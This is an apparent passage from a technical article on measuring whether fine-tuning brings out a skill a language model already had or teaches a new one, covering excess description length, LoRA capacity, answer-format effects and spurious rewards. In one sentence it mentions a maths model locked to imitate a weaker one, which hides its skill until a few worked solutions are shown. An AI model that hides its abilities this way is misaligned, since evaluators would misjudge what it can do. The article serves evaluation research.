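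The next table continues the two invented cases. For the latent skill, the loss stays at 0.4 bits after the fourth example. For the new skill, the loss follows the coverage model with K = 50 and Δ = 2.6, which reproduces the first four losses after rounding.

| Distinct examples | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent skill, total EDL (bits) | 3.4 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
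| Latent skill, EDL per example | 0.85 | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.003 |
| New skill, total EDL (bits) | 0.4 | 5.4 | 48 | 125 | 130 |
| New skill, EDL per example | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.74 | 0.49 | 0.13 |

For the new skill, EDL per example peaks at about 90 examples. An evaluator whose smallest training set had 256 examples would see EDL per example fall for both skills and might conclude that both were latent. Total EDL would still differ between the two skills by a factor of almost 40.

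The peak's location is still measured in examples. The formula holds for any loss that falls exponentially, whatever the reason, so EDL per example would also rise for a latent skill that surfaced ten times as fast as this new one, peaking at about nine examples. In an appendix, Donoway and colleagues work through a case in which the loss falls in a straight line, and EDL per example rises there too while the model is still learning. For EDL per example to fall from the start, the first example has to produce most of the drop in loss.

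They also expect a latent skill to have a small total EDL relative to the improvement. If we measure the improvement by the fall in test loss, this ratio is also a number of examples. Test loss falls by 2.6 bits per example for both skills, so the ratio is 1.3 examples for the latent skill, with an EDL of 3.4 bits, and 50 for the new skill, with an EDL of 130 bits.

Pieces that differ in frequency cause a further problem. Suppose there are 10,000 new pieces, each requiring 10 bits, with frequencies proportional to 1/k. These frequencies produce the log-linear climb that evaluators associate with teaching. EDL per example rises from 0.3 bits at 4 examples to 0.9 at 64, then stays between 0.9 and 1.0 bits up to 16,384 examples. So over most of a typical teaching curve, EDL per example would be flat instead of showing the predicted rise, though this would still differ from the steep fall for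 a latent skill.

Counting bits can distinguish two models whose accuracy curves are identical. Suppose that two models never use any of 500 software commands until it appears in a training example. One model was trained on the manual and gives the right command a probability of 1 in 16, but always gives another command a higher probability. The other has never seen the commands and gives the right one a probability of 1 in 65,536. Both make the same mistakes and improve at the same rate. But encoding each command takes 4 bits with the first model and 16 with the second, so their EDLs approach 2,000 and 8,000 bits. An evaluator could tell from this difference, but not from the test scores, that the first model was better prepared.

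### Tests on real models

*Bits That Count* (2026) tests these predictions on language models, and Donoway and colleagues summarise the results in their theory paper. The models were Llama 3 with 1 to 8 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 with 1.5 to 14 billion, and a 1-billion-parameter TinyStories model. The tasks included arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, following instructions and multi-step reasoning. The summary reports EDL per answer token rather than per example. EDL per token fell steadily for elicited skills but rose at first for taught ones.

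One control shuffled the answers so they no longer matched the questions. A model can memorise shuffled answers, but doing so doesn't help it on a held-out test, and EDL fell to nearly zero as predicted. This shows that EDL doesn't just measure the amount of training. The control doesn't help separate latent skills from new ones, though, since both involve a real pattern.

The best evidence comes from an experiment that changed what the model knew. The researchers first taught a model a relevant skill, such as multiplication written with an operator sign, and then fine-tuned it on the target task. This preparation changed the task's signature from that of teaching to that of elicitation, and reduced the amount of information needed by a factor of roughly 10 to 100.

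Because the researchers supplied the knowledge themselves, they could be sure it caused the change. However, a skill that a model has just learned from clear examples is probably easier to bring out than one it half-learned from scattered text. Some reduction was also expected, because a model that knows more about a task starts with lower losses, so the reversal of the signature is more informative.

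The tests also compared full fine-tuning with LoRA, a method that leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small set of added parameters. LoRA began to do noticeably worse once EDL passed a certain number of bits per trainable parameter. This threshold was about 0.01 to 0.1 bits for elicited skills and more than 1 bit for taught ones. With a million trainable parameters, that means 10,000 to 100,000 bits for an elicited skill and over a million for a taught one.

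An evaluator could look for this threshold by training adapters of several sizes and noting which ones fall behind full fine-tuning, but it is unclear why the lower threshold exists. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026) measured storage directly by training adapters on sequences of random tokens. On a small model, the adapters stored 2 to 3.4 bits per trainable parameter. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2025) estimated that whole language models can store 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter.

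Those figures are of the same order as the threshold for teaching, so a taught skill may fill an adapter. An elicited skill can't, because it takes up 0.1 bits or less and the adapter has room for at least 20 times as much. Donoway and colleagues say elicitation has the lower threshold because it requires less information, but they list the theoretical basis of both thresholds as an open question.

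The thresholds may also depend on where the adapter is placed in the model. In a half-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, Tan and colleagues found that adapters on the attention layers, which combine information from different positions in the text, stored 0.53 bits per parameter. Adapters of about the same size on the layers that process each position separately stored 2.27 bits per parameter. An attention-only adapter could therefore reach its capacity before it stored the 1 bit per parameter that is supposed to indicate teaching.

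Donoway devised the theory and also designed and ran the experiments, and there seems to be no independent replication yet. Tan and colleagues are a separate team, but their work doesn't test EDL. Random sequences contain no pattern that helps with new ones, so even an adapter that has memorized as many as it can hold should have an EDL of about zero.

### What can distort the count

EDL depends on how the model trains as well as on the skills it already has. Models usually train on batches, and every loss in a batch is computed before the model updates on that batch. With batches of 64, the first 64 answers in the invented example would each have a loss of 3.0 bits, even if training on a single answer was enough to bring out the latent skill. If the final test losses stayed the same, the EDL would be 64 × (3.0 − 0.4), or about 166 bits, for the latent skill and 64 × (3.0 − 1.1), or about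 122 bits, for the new one. The larger batch reverses the order, since training on one example at a time gave 3.4 bits for the latent skill and 48 for the new one.

A very small batch in the first pass avoids this problem, but EDL also depends on the learning rate. Donoway and colleagues compare two runs whose learning rates differ by a factor of ten. In the slower run, the losses stay high for longer, so the EDL is larger even if both runs reach the same final loss. They regard this as a real difference in how efficiently the two procedures extract information, and advise keeping the procedure fixed in comparisons. That advice conflicts with tuning the settings separately for each training-set size, which an evaluator should do when measuring accuracy. A reasonable compromise is to apply the same tuning rules to every model and report a model's EDL only alongside that of a reference model.

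Sampling error also grows with the training set, because the formula multiplies the test loss by n. Suppose losses on individual questions have a standard deviation of 1 bit. With 500 test questions, the average test loss has a standard error of 0.045 bits. For 4,096 training examples, the resulting error in EDL is 183 bits, far more than the 3.4 bits we are trying to measure. For 16 examples it is only 0.7 bits, but chance differences between the examples add an error of about 4 bits. Averaging over five shuffles would reduce the 4 bits to 1.8. Measuring a small EDL therefore requires many repeats on small training sets.

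Training for too long can make EDL negative if the final model predicts held-out answers worse than the model did on average during the first pass. EDL would also have fallen in one of Howard and Whitaker's runs, where the held-out loss rose even though the model was getting more answers right.

The average can also hide a skill that matters only on rare questions. If training reduces the loss by 5 bits on 2% of the questions, the average improvement is only 0.1 bits per question. An evaluator worried about one dangerous ability should therefore calculate EDL on questions that require it.

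Even an accurate count of bits doesn't settle whether a simple rule was new to the model. If the eight-symbol code pairs its symbols with eight others, learning it from scratch takes only log₂(8!), or about 15 bits. Unlocking a strongly locked latent skill can take more. EDL measures how much the model's predictions had to change, and a new but easy skill may require only a small change.

The theory so far covers only supervised fine-tuning. Tan and colleagues show why it may not apply to reinforcement learning, where the model trains on its own answers. They used both methods to train adapters to do three-digit addition. At equal accuracy, the supervised adapter held about three times as much information specific to its training examples. In another test, where some training records contained two-digit secrets, supervised training stored 92% of the information in them. Reinforcement learning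 stored none, because the model almost never guessed a secret and so received no reward for it.

### Trainable parameters and program length

Researchers can also limit how much information training adds, instead of measuring it. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* does this by training only a randomly chosen subset of parameters. Training 10 to 100 parameters was enough to recover up to half the performance gap, but recovering 95% of it took thousands to tens of thousands. The relationship between the number of parameters trained and the share of the gap recovered followed a logistic curve across task formats, subjects, model sizes and model families, including reasoning models.

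The curve resembles a learning curve with parameters on the horizontal axis, and the paper suggests that it might help distinguish elicitation from teaching. A large gain from a hundred parameters is good evidence of a latent skill, but the evidence weakens as the number of parameters grows. Tan and colleagues cite Hazan and colleagues (2026), who attached LoRA adapters to networks with random parameters and recovered most of the accuracy of full training. A small adapter can therefore learn some tasks without pretraining, so an evaluator needs to run the same test on an untrained model of the same design.

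The number of changed parameters can also greatly overstate how much a model learned. Vergara-Browne and colleagues discuss a finding that researchers can compress a fine-tuning update to about 1 bit per parameter. For a model with 3 billion parameters, that is 3 billion bits, but the largest dataset they used contains only about 30 million bits. An update can't contain more information about a task than the data that produced it, so most of the 3 billion bits must be unrelated to the task.

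They use their own measure, program length, to define the information that a model contains about a task:

$$I(T_\delta;\theta) = C(T_\delta) - C(T_\delta \mid \theta)$$

C(T_δ) is the length of the shortest program that reaches score δ on task T without the model, and C(T_δ | θ) is the length when the program can use the model's parameters θ. The difference between the two lengths measures how much easier the task becomes for someone who has a copy of the model. For a dangerous task, this is close to what people deciding whether to release the model want to know.

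Nobody can calculate either length exactly, and for a hard task even estimating the first isn't practical. The length of any working program is an upper limit on the second. For example, Vergara-Browne and colleagues used a program of 3,992 bits to raise the 7-billion-parameter Olmo3 model's English-to-French translation score from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations. The model needed little outside information to translate much better, so most of the information it used was already in the model.

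Failing to find a short program is much weaker evidence than finding one. Chen and colleagues (2025) argued that reasoning is more than a superficial addition to a pretrained model, because training only the output layer did not produce good scores on grade-school maths problems. Vergara-Browne and colleagues found other programs for the same model that were shorter and scored much higher. They don't specify how short a program must be to count as superficial, because they know of no principled cut-off. EDL has no known principled cut-off either, so both measures need known cases for comparison.

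The two measures are closely related. In one type of program that Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried, the model compresses each batch of training data just before training on it. The length of the compressed data is the first term of EDL, without the subtraction. For the latent skill in the invented example, 1,024 examples would take 413 bits to send, although the model absorbs only 3.4 bits from them. The 413-bit figure is more relevant to how much an outsider must supply, though the outsider could stop after four examples and send 5 bits.

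### Could the model already produce the answer?

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, base the distinction on what the model could do before training. A language model gives nearly every possible text some probability above zero, so they consider only the behaviours it can produce in practice, within limits on sampling, search and further training. They call this set the model's accessible support. Elicitation makes behaviours in the set more common, while creation adds new ones to it.

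Behaviours can be divided into three groups by how hard they are to reach. Some appear regularly in ordinary samples. Others are rare but appear if someone draws enough samples, and these are easy to mistake for new skills when training makes them common. The third group requires a series of improbable steps, such as those in a long plan, so ordinary sampling seldom produces them.

When sampling can produce a behaviour, an evaluator can draw many answers from the model before fine-tuning it. If each answer has a probability p of being correct, the chance of at least one correct answer in N attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With p = 0.1%, a single attempt nearly always fails, but a thousand attempts yield at least one correct answer 63% of the time.

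This approach also covers reinforcement learning, which EDL does not. In a common form of it, training rewards good answers but penalises the model for moving far from its original behaviour. In the ideal solution, a rare answer a overtakes a common answer b when

$$\frac{R_a - R_b}{\beta} > \ln\frac{p_b}{p_a}$$

where R is the reward, p the original probability, and β the strength of the penalty. If b was originally a thousand times as likely as a, the left side has to exceed 6.9. Just below that value a is still the less likely answer, and just above it a is the more likely one. The model's top answer can therefore change suddenly even though training has only shifted probability between answers it could already give.

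Li and Liu offer accessible support as a diagnostic concept but don't give one set way to estimate it, and the result depends on how many samples the evaluator draws. The answers must also be hard to guess, because a model that chooses at random on a four-option question has a 94% chance of being right at least once in ten attempts.

In the experiment by Gekhman and colleagues, sampling predicted what fine-tuning could bring out. After training, the model still answered almost none of the held-out questions that it had never got right in samples before training. But sampling would have misled an evaluator about the maths model that Greenblatt and colleagues locked by having it imitate a much weaker one. The locked model hardly ever wrote a correct solution unaided, although a few worked solutions were enough to bring out the skill.

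## How much of an early jump is the model learning the answer format?

Learning curves and excess description length (EDL) both reflect any improvement in a model's answers, including in how it presents them. A model can solve a problem and still score zero because the grading software can't find its answer. A few demonstrations may fix that, making the score jump.

Format is everything a test requires of an answer apart from its content. The grading software may look for the answer in a particular place, such as inside a box or after a set marker. It may accept "B" but not "the second option". Length matters if the software cuts answers off at a fixed limit. The model also has to stop after answering, because if it continues with a new problem, the software may grade the wrong number.

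When format is the only obstacle, the model already had the skill and its starting score understated its ability. An evaluator would then be right to read the jump as a sign of a latent skill. The demonstrations taught the model only the answer format, which a sentence of instructions might have conveyed.

A format jump can also occur when the model lacks the skill. Suppose a model knows nothing about a subject and answers four-option questions with short essays instead of letters, so it scores 0%. After eight examples it always gives a letter and scores about 25% by guessing. Learning the subject might take thousands of examples, so the curve stays near 25% for a long time. An evaluator who stops at 64 examples sees a jump and a plateau, and may wrongly conclude that the skill was latent and that the model has reached its limit. Here the evaluator could catch the mistake by noticing that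 25% is the chance level, but a model with some knowledge of the subject could level off at any score.

### Splitting the score

If the software gives no credit for answers it can't read, the score is the share of answers that are readable, r, times the share of readable answers that are correct, c. These figures are invented:

| | Before fine-tuning | After 16 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Readable answers (r) | 40% | 98% |
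| Correct among readable answers (c) | 70% | 71% |
| Score (r × c) | 28% | 70% |

To divide the gain between format and correctness, multiply the change in each share by the average of the other:

$$\Delta\text{score} = \Delta r \cdot \bar{c} + \Delta c \cdot \bar{r}$$

The change in readability contributes 0.58 × 0.705, or 41 points, and the change in correctness contributes 0.01 × 0.69, or less than one point. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have taught the model almost nothing except how to present its answers.

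That conclusion depends on the 40% of answers that were readable at the start being typical of the rest, and they may not be. A model might reach a readable answer on easy problems but fail to reach one on hard problems. Suppose it could solve 70% of the problems it answered readably but only 40% of the others. Its true ability at the start was then 0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 40%, or 52%. Fine-tuning raised this to about 71%, an improvement of 19 points that the table shows as one point. We can conclude only from the readable answers that the starting ability was between 28%, if every unreadable answer was wrong, and 88%, if every one was right.

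An evaluator can narrow that range by having a person or another model read the unreadable answers. The evaluator can also group the test questions by whether the original model answered them readably, then compare the fine-tuned model's scores on the two groups. If it does equally well on both, the unreadable answers probably didn't come from harder questions.

### Reinforcement learning on one problem

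Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, produced about as early a jump as a learning curve can show. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model pretrained with a focus on mathematics, rewarding it for writing solutions that ended in the correct answer.

Training on a single geometry problem raised the model's score on MATH500, a test of 500 competition-style problems, from 36.0% to 73.6%. Training on two problems gave 74.8%, and training on a set of 1,209 that included the first one gave 73.6% again. Plotted against the number of distinct examples, the score rises about 38 points at the first example and then stays roughly flat.

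The model trained on only one example, but it had attempted that problem about two million times by its best result, which came after 2,000 steps of 1,024 attempts each. The model generated all those attempts itself, and the only information from outside was the problem and its answer. The original model already got that answer in 22% of attempts. One geometry problem can't contain the algebra, number theory and probability that MATH500 also tests, so the model must already have had most of what it needed.

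To find out how much of the gain was format, Wang and colleagues ran the training again, but rewarded any solution in which the software could find a final answer, right or wrong. This raised the score to about 65%. In the version published at the NeurIPS conference, they put the improvement beyond format correction at 8.6 points. So 29 of the 37.6 points gained, or roughly three-quarters, could come from training that never checked whether the answer was right.

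Some of the remaining 8.6 points may also come from learning the format. After training on all 1,209 problems with the correctness reward, the model put a final answer in the required box on every MATH500 problem, compared with only 94% after training with the format reward.

Wang and colleagues also tracked the share of answers that were boxed during training on another single problem, about the pressure of wind on a sail. The last row of this table divides the score by that share, assuming that only boxed answers earned credit.

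| Training step | 0 | 20 | 60 | 500 | 1,300 | 1,860 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions with a boxed answer | 60% | 84% | 97% | 97% | 97% | 94% |
| Score on MATH500 | 36% | 54% | 70% | 70% | 72% | 74% |
| Correct among boxed answers | 60% | 64% | 72% | 73% | 75% | 79% |

If we divide the 38-point gain as we did in the invented case, about 24 points come from readability and about 14 from correctness. Most of the gain came in the first 60 steps, while the model was learning to box its answers. The score then rose another four points even though the share of boxed answers fell slightly, so better boxing can't explain the later gain. But four points is only 21 questions, which is not far beyond what chance could produce.

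Wang and colleagues had a larger model, QwQ-32B, grade the same solutions without requiring boxed answers. The original model scored 35.8%, almost the same as the software had given it, because hardly any of the unboxed solutions contained correct answers. Its score would have been much higher if it had been solving problems and only forgetting the box.

The original model's main problem was that it didn't finish its solutions. In as many as 40% of its MATH500 solutions, it repeated itself at the end, which can prevent it from reaching an answer. Whether this is a format problem depends partly on the definition. The model needed no new mathematics to stop repeating itself, but an evaluator who read its solutions would have agreed with the low score.

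The results for another model fit this explanation. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct repeated itself in only about 2% of its solutions, and training on the wind-pressure problem raised its score only from 40.8% to 45.8%. The two models differ in many other ways, so this is supporting evidence at best.

Some of the gain seems to depend on the content of the training problem. Wang and colleagues reduced the wind-pressure problem to its hardest step, finding the cube root of 2,048. Training on that step alone gave 65.4%, about the same as the format reward, while the full problem gave 72.8%. They suggest that the full problem involves several kinds of step, which lets the model explore more ways of reasoning. This exploration could still be bringing out existing skills, and they take their results as strong evidence that the original models could already reason well.

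The format share also varies between tests. On Minerva Math, a harder test, training on the 1,209 problems raised the score from 8.1% to 32.4% with the correctness reward but only to 17.6% with the format reward, so learning the format explains about 39% of the gain. An evaluator therefore can't measure the format share on one test and subtract it from the results on another.

### Models that have already practised the test

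How much of the answer format a model still has to learn depends on its pretraining data. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) compared 56 pretrained models ranging from 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They divided the models into those trained before and after November 2023, because around then developers began to report including instructions and question-and-answer material in pretraining. They use "training on the test task" to mean training on the kind of task a test uses, as distinct from training on leaked test questions.

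Newer models also tend to use more computing power, so the comparison has to allow for that. They fitted the formula

$$A = \alpha\,\max(0,\ \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r$$

where A is accuracy, C is the computation used in pretraining, c_e is the point at which models begin to do better than chance, and r is the chance score. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the advantage of being newer at the same amount of computation. It was 7.3 points on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, and 19.1 points on the maths problems of GSM8K.

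Then they gave every model the same additional training. For MMLU this was about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests, and for GSM8K about 600,000 maths problems. The advantage of the newer models shrank to 0.5 points on both tests, too little to distinguish from zero. Many of the older models went from guessing to well above chance, while the newer models gained comparatively little.

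Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also created the advantage themselves. They trained copies of the older models on the same task data, and the copies scored higher than the originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K. When they trained both groups further, the difference fell to 0.6 points on each test.

A model could learn a good deal of mathematics from 600,000 problems, as well as the answer format, so the GSM8K result doesn't show that the older models had the same skill as the newer ones and only presented it badly. The evidence about format is better for multiple choice. Evaluators usually score two other tests, ARC Challenge and HellaSwag, by checking which of the four possible answers the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question. Scored this way, newer models had no significant advantage. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues rewrote the same questions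 as multiple choice, with the options listed and the model asked to pick one, the newer models had an advantage about as large as the one on MMLU. The questions required the same knowledge both times, so the newer models were better at handling multiple-choice questions.

Learning the answer format can distort comparisons between learning curves. Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a recent model has a skill, and uses an older model that lacks it as the reference. On a multiple-choice test, the older model's score may jump because it is learning to pick a letter, while the recent model's score starts high and stays flat. The evaluator might then conclude from the jump that the task itself is quick to learn. A reference model needs to match the model under test in practice with the format as well as in general ability.

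Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues recommend giving all models the same task training before comparing them. This is a sensible way to rank models, but it would spoil a learning curve, because training on 100,000 relevant questions could bring out or teach the skill before the evaluator starts measuring it. Preliminary training for a learning curve should teach only the answer format.

### What a thousand examples taught

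Much of the belief that a few examples are enough comes from LIMA, a set of 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and answers that Zhou and colleagues published in 2023. They fine-tuned a pretrained model on it, and judges often liked the model's responses as well as those of models with far more training. This result was the basis for their superficial alignment hypothesis, that training after pretraining mostly teaches style and format.

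Raghavendra and colleagues object that LIMA was judged mainly on open-ended conversation, where style matters a lot. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama-3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 of GSM8K's training problems. On the GSM8K test, the LIMA copy got 14.7% right and the maths copy 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared their responses to the same problems, it chose the LIMA copy's 84.4% of the time and the maths copy's 0.24%. A learning curve that plotted these choices would have risen for a model that got most of the problems wrong.

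GPT-4o sometimes preferred the more accurate model. On questions that need several steps of reasoning about facts, it preferred the copy trained on that task, which scored 36% against 21% for LIMA.

However, the gap in maths scores could be partly due to format. GSM8K's training solutions break each problem into smaller questions and put a marker before the final answer, and LIMA's conversations don't teach a model to do that. The maths copy had 1,000 examples from which to learn the format the test requires.

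To separate the two effects, Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-4o label every wrong answer from the original Llama-3 8B and from copies trained on 100 examples, 1,000 examples and the full training set. A wrong answer could have a formatting error, a reasoning error or both, and in maths also an arithmetic error. Formatting had essentially stopped improving after 100 examples, while reasoning and arithmetic errors kept falling up to the full 7,500 problems.

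They also report that the total number of mistakes tracked reasoning errors more closely than formatting errors. In maths, r² was 0.98 for reasoning errors and 0.93 for formatting errors, and on the multi-step questions it was 0.99 and 0.83. (An r² of 1 would mean the two numbers rise and fall in exact proportion.) With only four versions of the model on each task, a difference like that between 0.98 and 0.93 is very weak evidence. Reasoning errors also kept falling after formatting had stopped improving, which is better evidence.

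A learning curve can therefore rise early mainly because the model is learning the answer format, and later mainly because more of its answers are correct. The hypothesis describes the early part fairly well. The later part counts against the claim that a few examples are enough for any task, although better reasoning after 7,500 examples could still come from existing skills that surface slowly.

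Vergara-Browne and colleagues point out that supporters of the hypothesis have relied on different kinds of evidence. Some show that a model can adapt with few examples, some that it can adapt with few changed parameters, and others that a well-designed prompt is enough. The evidence from prompting is the most useful for an evaluator worried about format, because a prompt can describe the format before any training begins.

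### Why bits per example can fall and then rise

Donoway and colleagues expect EDL per example to fall early on when a skill is latent. They warn that format learning can also cause this early fall, even when the skill is new.

The calculation is easiest if we assume, as they do, that losses fall in a straight line. Suppose the format part of each answer contributes L_F bits of loss at the start and none once the model has seen n_F examples. The part that requires the skill contributes L_C bits at the start and none after n_C examples, where n_C is much larger than n_F.

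Now take a training set of n examples, with n between n_F and n_C. The format losses add up to the area of a triangle, n_F L_F/2. Since the final model no longer makes format errors, there is nothing to subtract, and the whole amount counts towards EDL. For the skill, the average loss during training is L_C(1 − n/2n_C) and the final test loss is L_C(1 − n/n_C). The difference is nL_C/(2n_C) for each example. Adding the two parts gives

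$$\frac{\text{EDL}}{n} = \frac{n_F L_F}{2n} + \frac{n L_C}{2 n_C}$$

The first term shrinks because a fixed number of bits is spread over more and more examples. The second grows because the model is still learning the skill. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, at

$$n = \sqrt{\frac{n_F L_F\, n_C}{L_C}}$$

In a hypothetical case, the format accounts for 2 bits and takes 10 examples to learn, and the skill accounts for 4 bits and takes 10,000. The minimum is then at √50,000, or about 224 examples.

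| Distinct examples | 16 | 64 | 200 | 1,024 | 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bits per example from format | 0.625 | 0.156 | 0.050 | 0.010 | 0.002 |
| Bits per example from the skill | 0.003 | 0.013 | 0.040 | 0.205 | 0.819 |
| EDL per example | 0.63 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.82 |

An evaluator who measures from 16 to 200 examples would see EDL per example fall by a factor of seven, which is the pattern for elicitation, even though the model has learned only 2% of the skill after 200 examples. The test loss would also be misleading because it seems to jump and then plateau, dropping from 6 bits to about 4 over the first ten examples and reaching only 3.92 bits at 200.

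Larger training sets would settle the question, if the evaluator has enough examples, but starting with smaller ones wouldn't. Under these assumptions, EDL per example rises over the first ten examples, but it would also rise for a latent skill that took ten examples to surface. Harder skills require larger training sets. If the skill took a million examples to learn instead of 10,000, EDL per example would keep falling until about 2,240 examples.

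### Controls for format

The easiest control is to measure the starting score, before fine-tuning, with a prompt that describes the answer format and includes a few solved examples, which is called few-shot prompting. The table gives MATH500 scores from Wang and colleagues, which show how much the choice of prompt matters. The last row gives the score after training on the wind-pressure problem, and the row above it gives the score when the prompt included that problem and a solution the model had written itself.

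| | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No examples in the prompt | 36.0% | 51.0% |
| One of the developer's standard examples | 34.6% | 54.0% |
| All four standard examples | 49.8% | 59.2% |
| The wind-pressure problem | 59.0% | 75.4% |
| Reinforcement learning on that problem | 72.8% | 79.2% |

Training seems to have added 28 points to the larger model when measured from the first row, but it added four when measured from the best prompt. For the smaller model, the figures are 37 and 14. Including one standard example in the prompt made the smaller model slightly worse, so a single few-shot prompt is not a safe baseline, and an evaluator should try several and use the best.

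Examples in a prompt can bring out a skill as well as show the format. An evaluator can measure the effect of the format alone by using examples with the same layout from an easy, unrelated subject, such as a few multiple-choice spelling questions before a chemistry test. If the score rises by 30 points, that gain came from the format and not from any chemistry in the examples.

Another option is to change the scoring. An accuracy measure can accept a correct answer in any format, or compare the probabilities of the possible answers, as is usual for ARC. For EDL, Donoway and colleagues recommend counting only the tokens that contain the answer. In the invented case above, this removes the format term, so EDL per example rises from the start.

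The rise may be hard to see, though. At 200 examples, the skill accounts for only 8 bits in total. If losses on individual questions vary by about 1 bit and the test has 500 questions, the sampling error is around 17 bits, so the evaluator couldn't distinguish the total from zero. At 1,024 examples, the total is about 210 bits and the error is around 56, so the evaluator could. Scoring only the answer prevents a false sign of elicitation, but the evaluator still needs a large training set to find evidence of teaching.

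Loss on the final answer can also be misleading when the demonstrations include worked solutions, because during fine-tuning the model predicts each token after seeing all the earlier ones. If a solution ends with "3 × 4 = 12, so the answer is 12", the model can predict the final 12 by copying it, so the loss on that token will be small even if the model couldn't have solved the problem. The evaluator should either include the loss on the steps that require the skill, or measure the loss on the answer without showing the model the solution.

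The most direct control is to fine-tune a second copy of the model on examples that have the right format but no useful answers. Shuffling the answers is an easy way to make these examples, and researchers did this when they tested EDL. Any improvement in this copy over the original must come from something other than the correct answers. In a hypothetical case, 64 shuffled examples raise the score from 28% to 60%, and 64 correct ones raise it to 70%. Only the last ten points depend on the answers being correct.

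With EDL, the same control should leave only the format bits. Donoway and colleagues prove that EDL is zero on average for random labels, but the proof covers labels with no pattern at all. Shuffled answers still share a wrapper and a typical length, which a model can learn. In the invented case above, EDL for shuffled answers would be about 10 bits if the evaluator counts every token, and about zero if the evaluator counts only the answers.

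An experiment by Raghavendra and colleagues shows how large such an effect can be, although they designed it for another purpose. They wrote 100 questions about news events from after Llama-3 8B's pretraining data ends. The original model answered 8% correctly. After fine-tuning on multi-step questions with no information about these events, it answered 32% correctly. The training can't have supplied the facts, so the extra 24 points may come from better guesses or from answering in the expected form.

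A model trained on shuffled answers for long enough may also learn to give wrong answers, and the control would then underestimate the effect of format. Using few examples and stopping early reduces this risk. Another option is to have the model answer the training questions itself, then rewrite its answers in the required format without correcting them. These examples add no outside knowledge and don't push the model away from the answers it already gives. The format reward that Wang and colleagues used is the reinforcement learning equivalent, since it rewards readable answers whether or not they are right.

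An evaluator can also train the model on format first, so that the learning curve begins after the model has learned it. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) did something close to this with OLMo-2-1B, a one-billion-parameter model. A small amount of fine-tuning on only the form of a solution was enough to teach the model that form, and its reasoning then improved during reinforcement learning. The paper suggests that larger models may need even less of this preparation. If an evaluator gives every model the same short preparation and starts counting examples only afterward, an early jump is much less likely to come from learning the format and more likely to reflect the skill.

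## When has a quick jump been misleading?

Even when format plays no part, a score can jump for reasons other than the tested skill. Fine-tuning may bring out memorized answers, or a habit that happens to suit one test. The model had those answers or that habit before fine-tuning, so the usual reading is partly correct, but an evaluator who concludes that it had the tested skill will be wrong about what the model can do.

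People who train models, like those who test them, commonly take a quick jump as a sign that the skill was already there. *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, a newsletter article from Interconnects, treats fast gains after pretraining as behaviour already in the model that training extracts and amplifies. It argues that it is hard to know when a skill is entirely new, and often safer to assume that the model was exposed to it in pretraining. Mathematics in the Qwen2.5 models at first seemed to be a perfect example.

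### Rewards at random

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model. They compared the usual reward for correct answers with rewards that carried less information about correctness, or none. The table gives the gains on MATH-500, where the model scored 49.4% before training.

| What earned a reward | Gain after 300 steps |
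|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 points |
| The answer the original model gave most often | 27.1 points |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 points |
| Half of all answers, chosen at random | 21.4 points |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 points |

Most of these curves rose steeply within the first 50 steps, though the random reward took longer to have its full effect. The curves plot training steps rather than distinct examples, but the random reward would also produce an extreme point on an ordinary learning curve, because the model gained 21 points without being told any correct answers.

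Random rewards can't teach a model mathematics, so Shao and colleagues concluded that training had surfaced something from pretraining. They took the results as support for the view that this kind of training triggers latent reasoning abilities. An evaluator could easily go further and record that the model had a hidden ability to solve competition problems.

Results from other model families made that conclusion doubtful. When Shao and colleagues trained eight more models in the same way, the random and wrong-answer rewards almost never helped the Llama and OLMo models and sometimes made them worse. They also repeated the one-example reinforcement learning described earlier, which again worked well on Qwen models but often failed to improve the others.

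They then looked at how the Qwen model solved the problems. In 65% of its solutions, it wrote a Python program and then the output it expected, although it had no way to run code. These solutions were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the others. (A table in the same paper gives 35.0% for the others, but only 28.0% fits the overall score of 49.4%.) Under most of the rewards, the share of solutions with code rose to about 90% within 15 steps. Under the random reward, it rose more slowly, to 95.6%.

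If every solution had contained code and been right 60.9% of the time, the score would have risen by 11.5 points, about half the gain from random rewards. This estimate assumes that the problems the model answered without code were no harder than the rest. Shao and colleagues tested the idea more directly by making the model begin each solution with "Let's solve this using Python." Its score rose to 64.4% without any training. The same opening cut the score of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%.

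They also tried withholding the reward from any solution that contained code. Rewarding boxed answers then stopped helping. But rewarding wrong answers still helped as much as before on MATH-500, so the code habit can't explain all of the improvement.

Writing out a calculation as a program is a real way to solve problems, so the training did elicit something useful, though narrower than mathematical reasoning. The model stayed accurate when the researchers changed the numbers in familiar problems, but in their examples it stopped writing code when they retold a problem with a different story.

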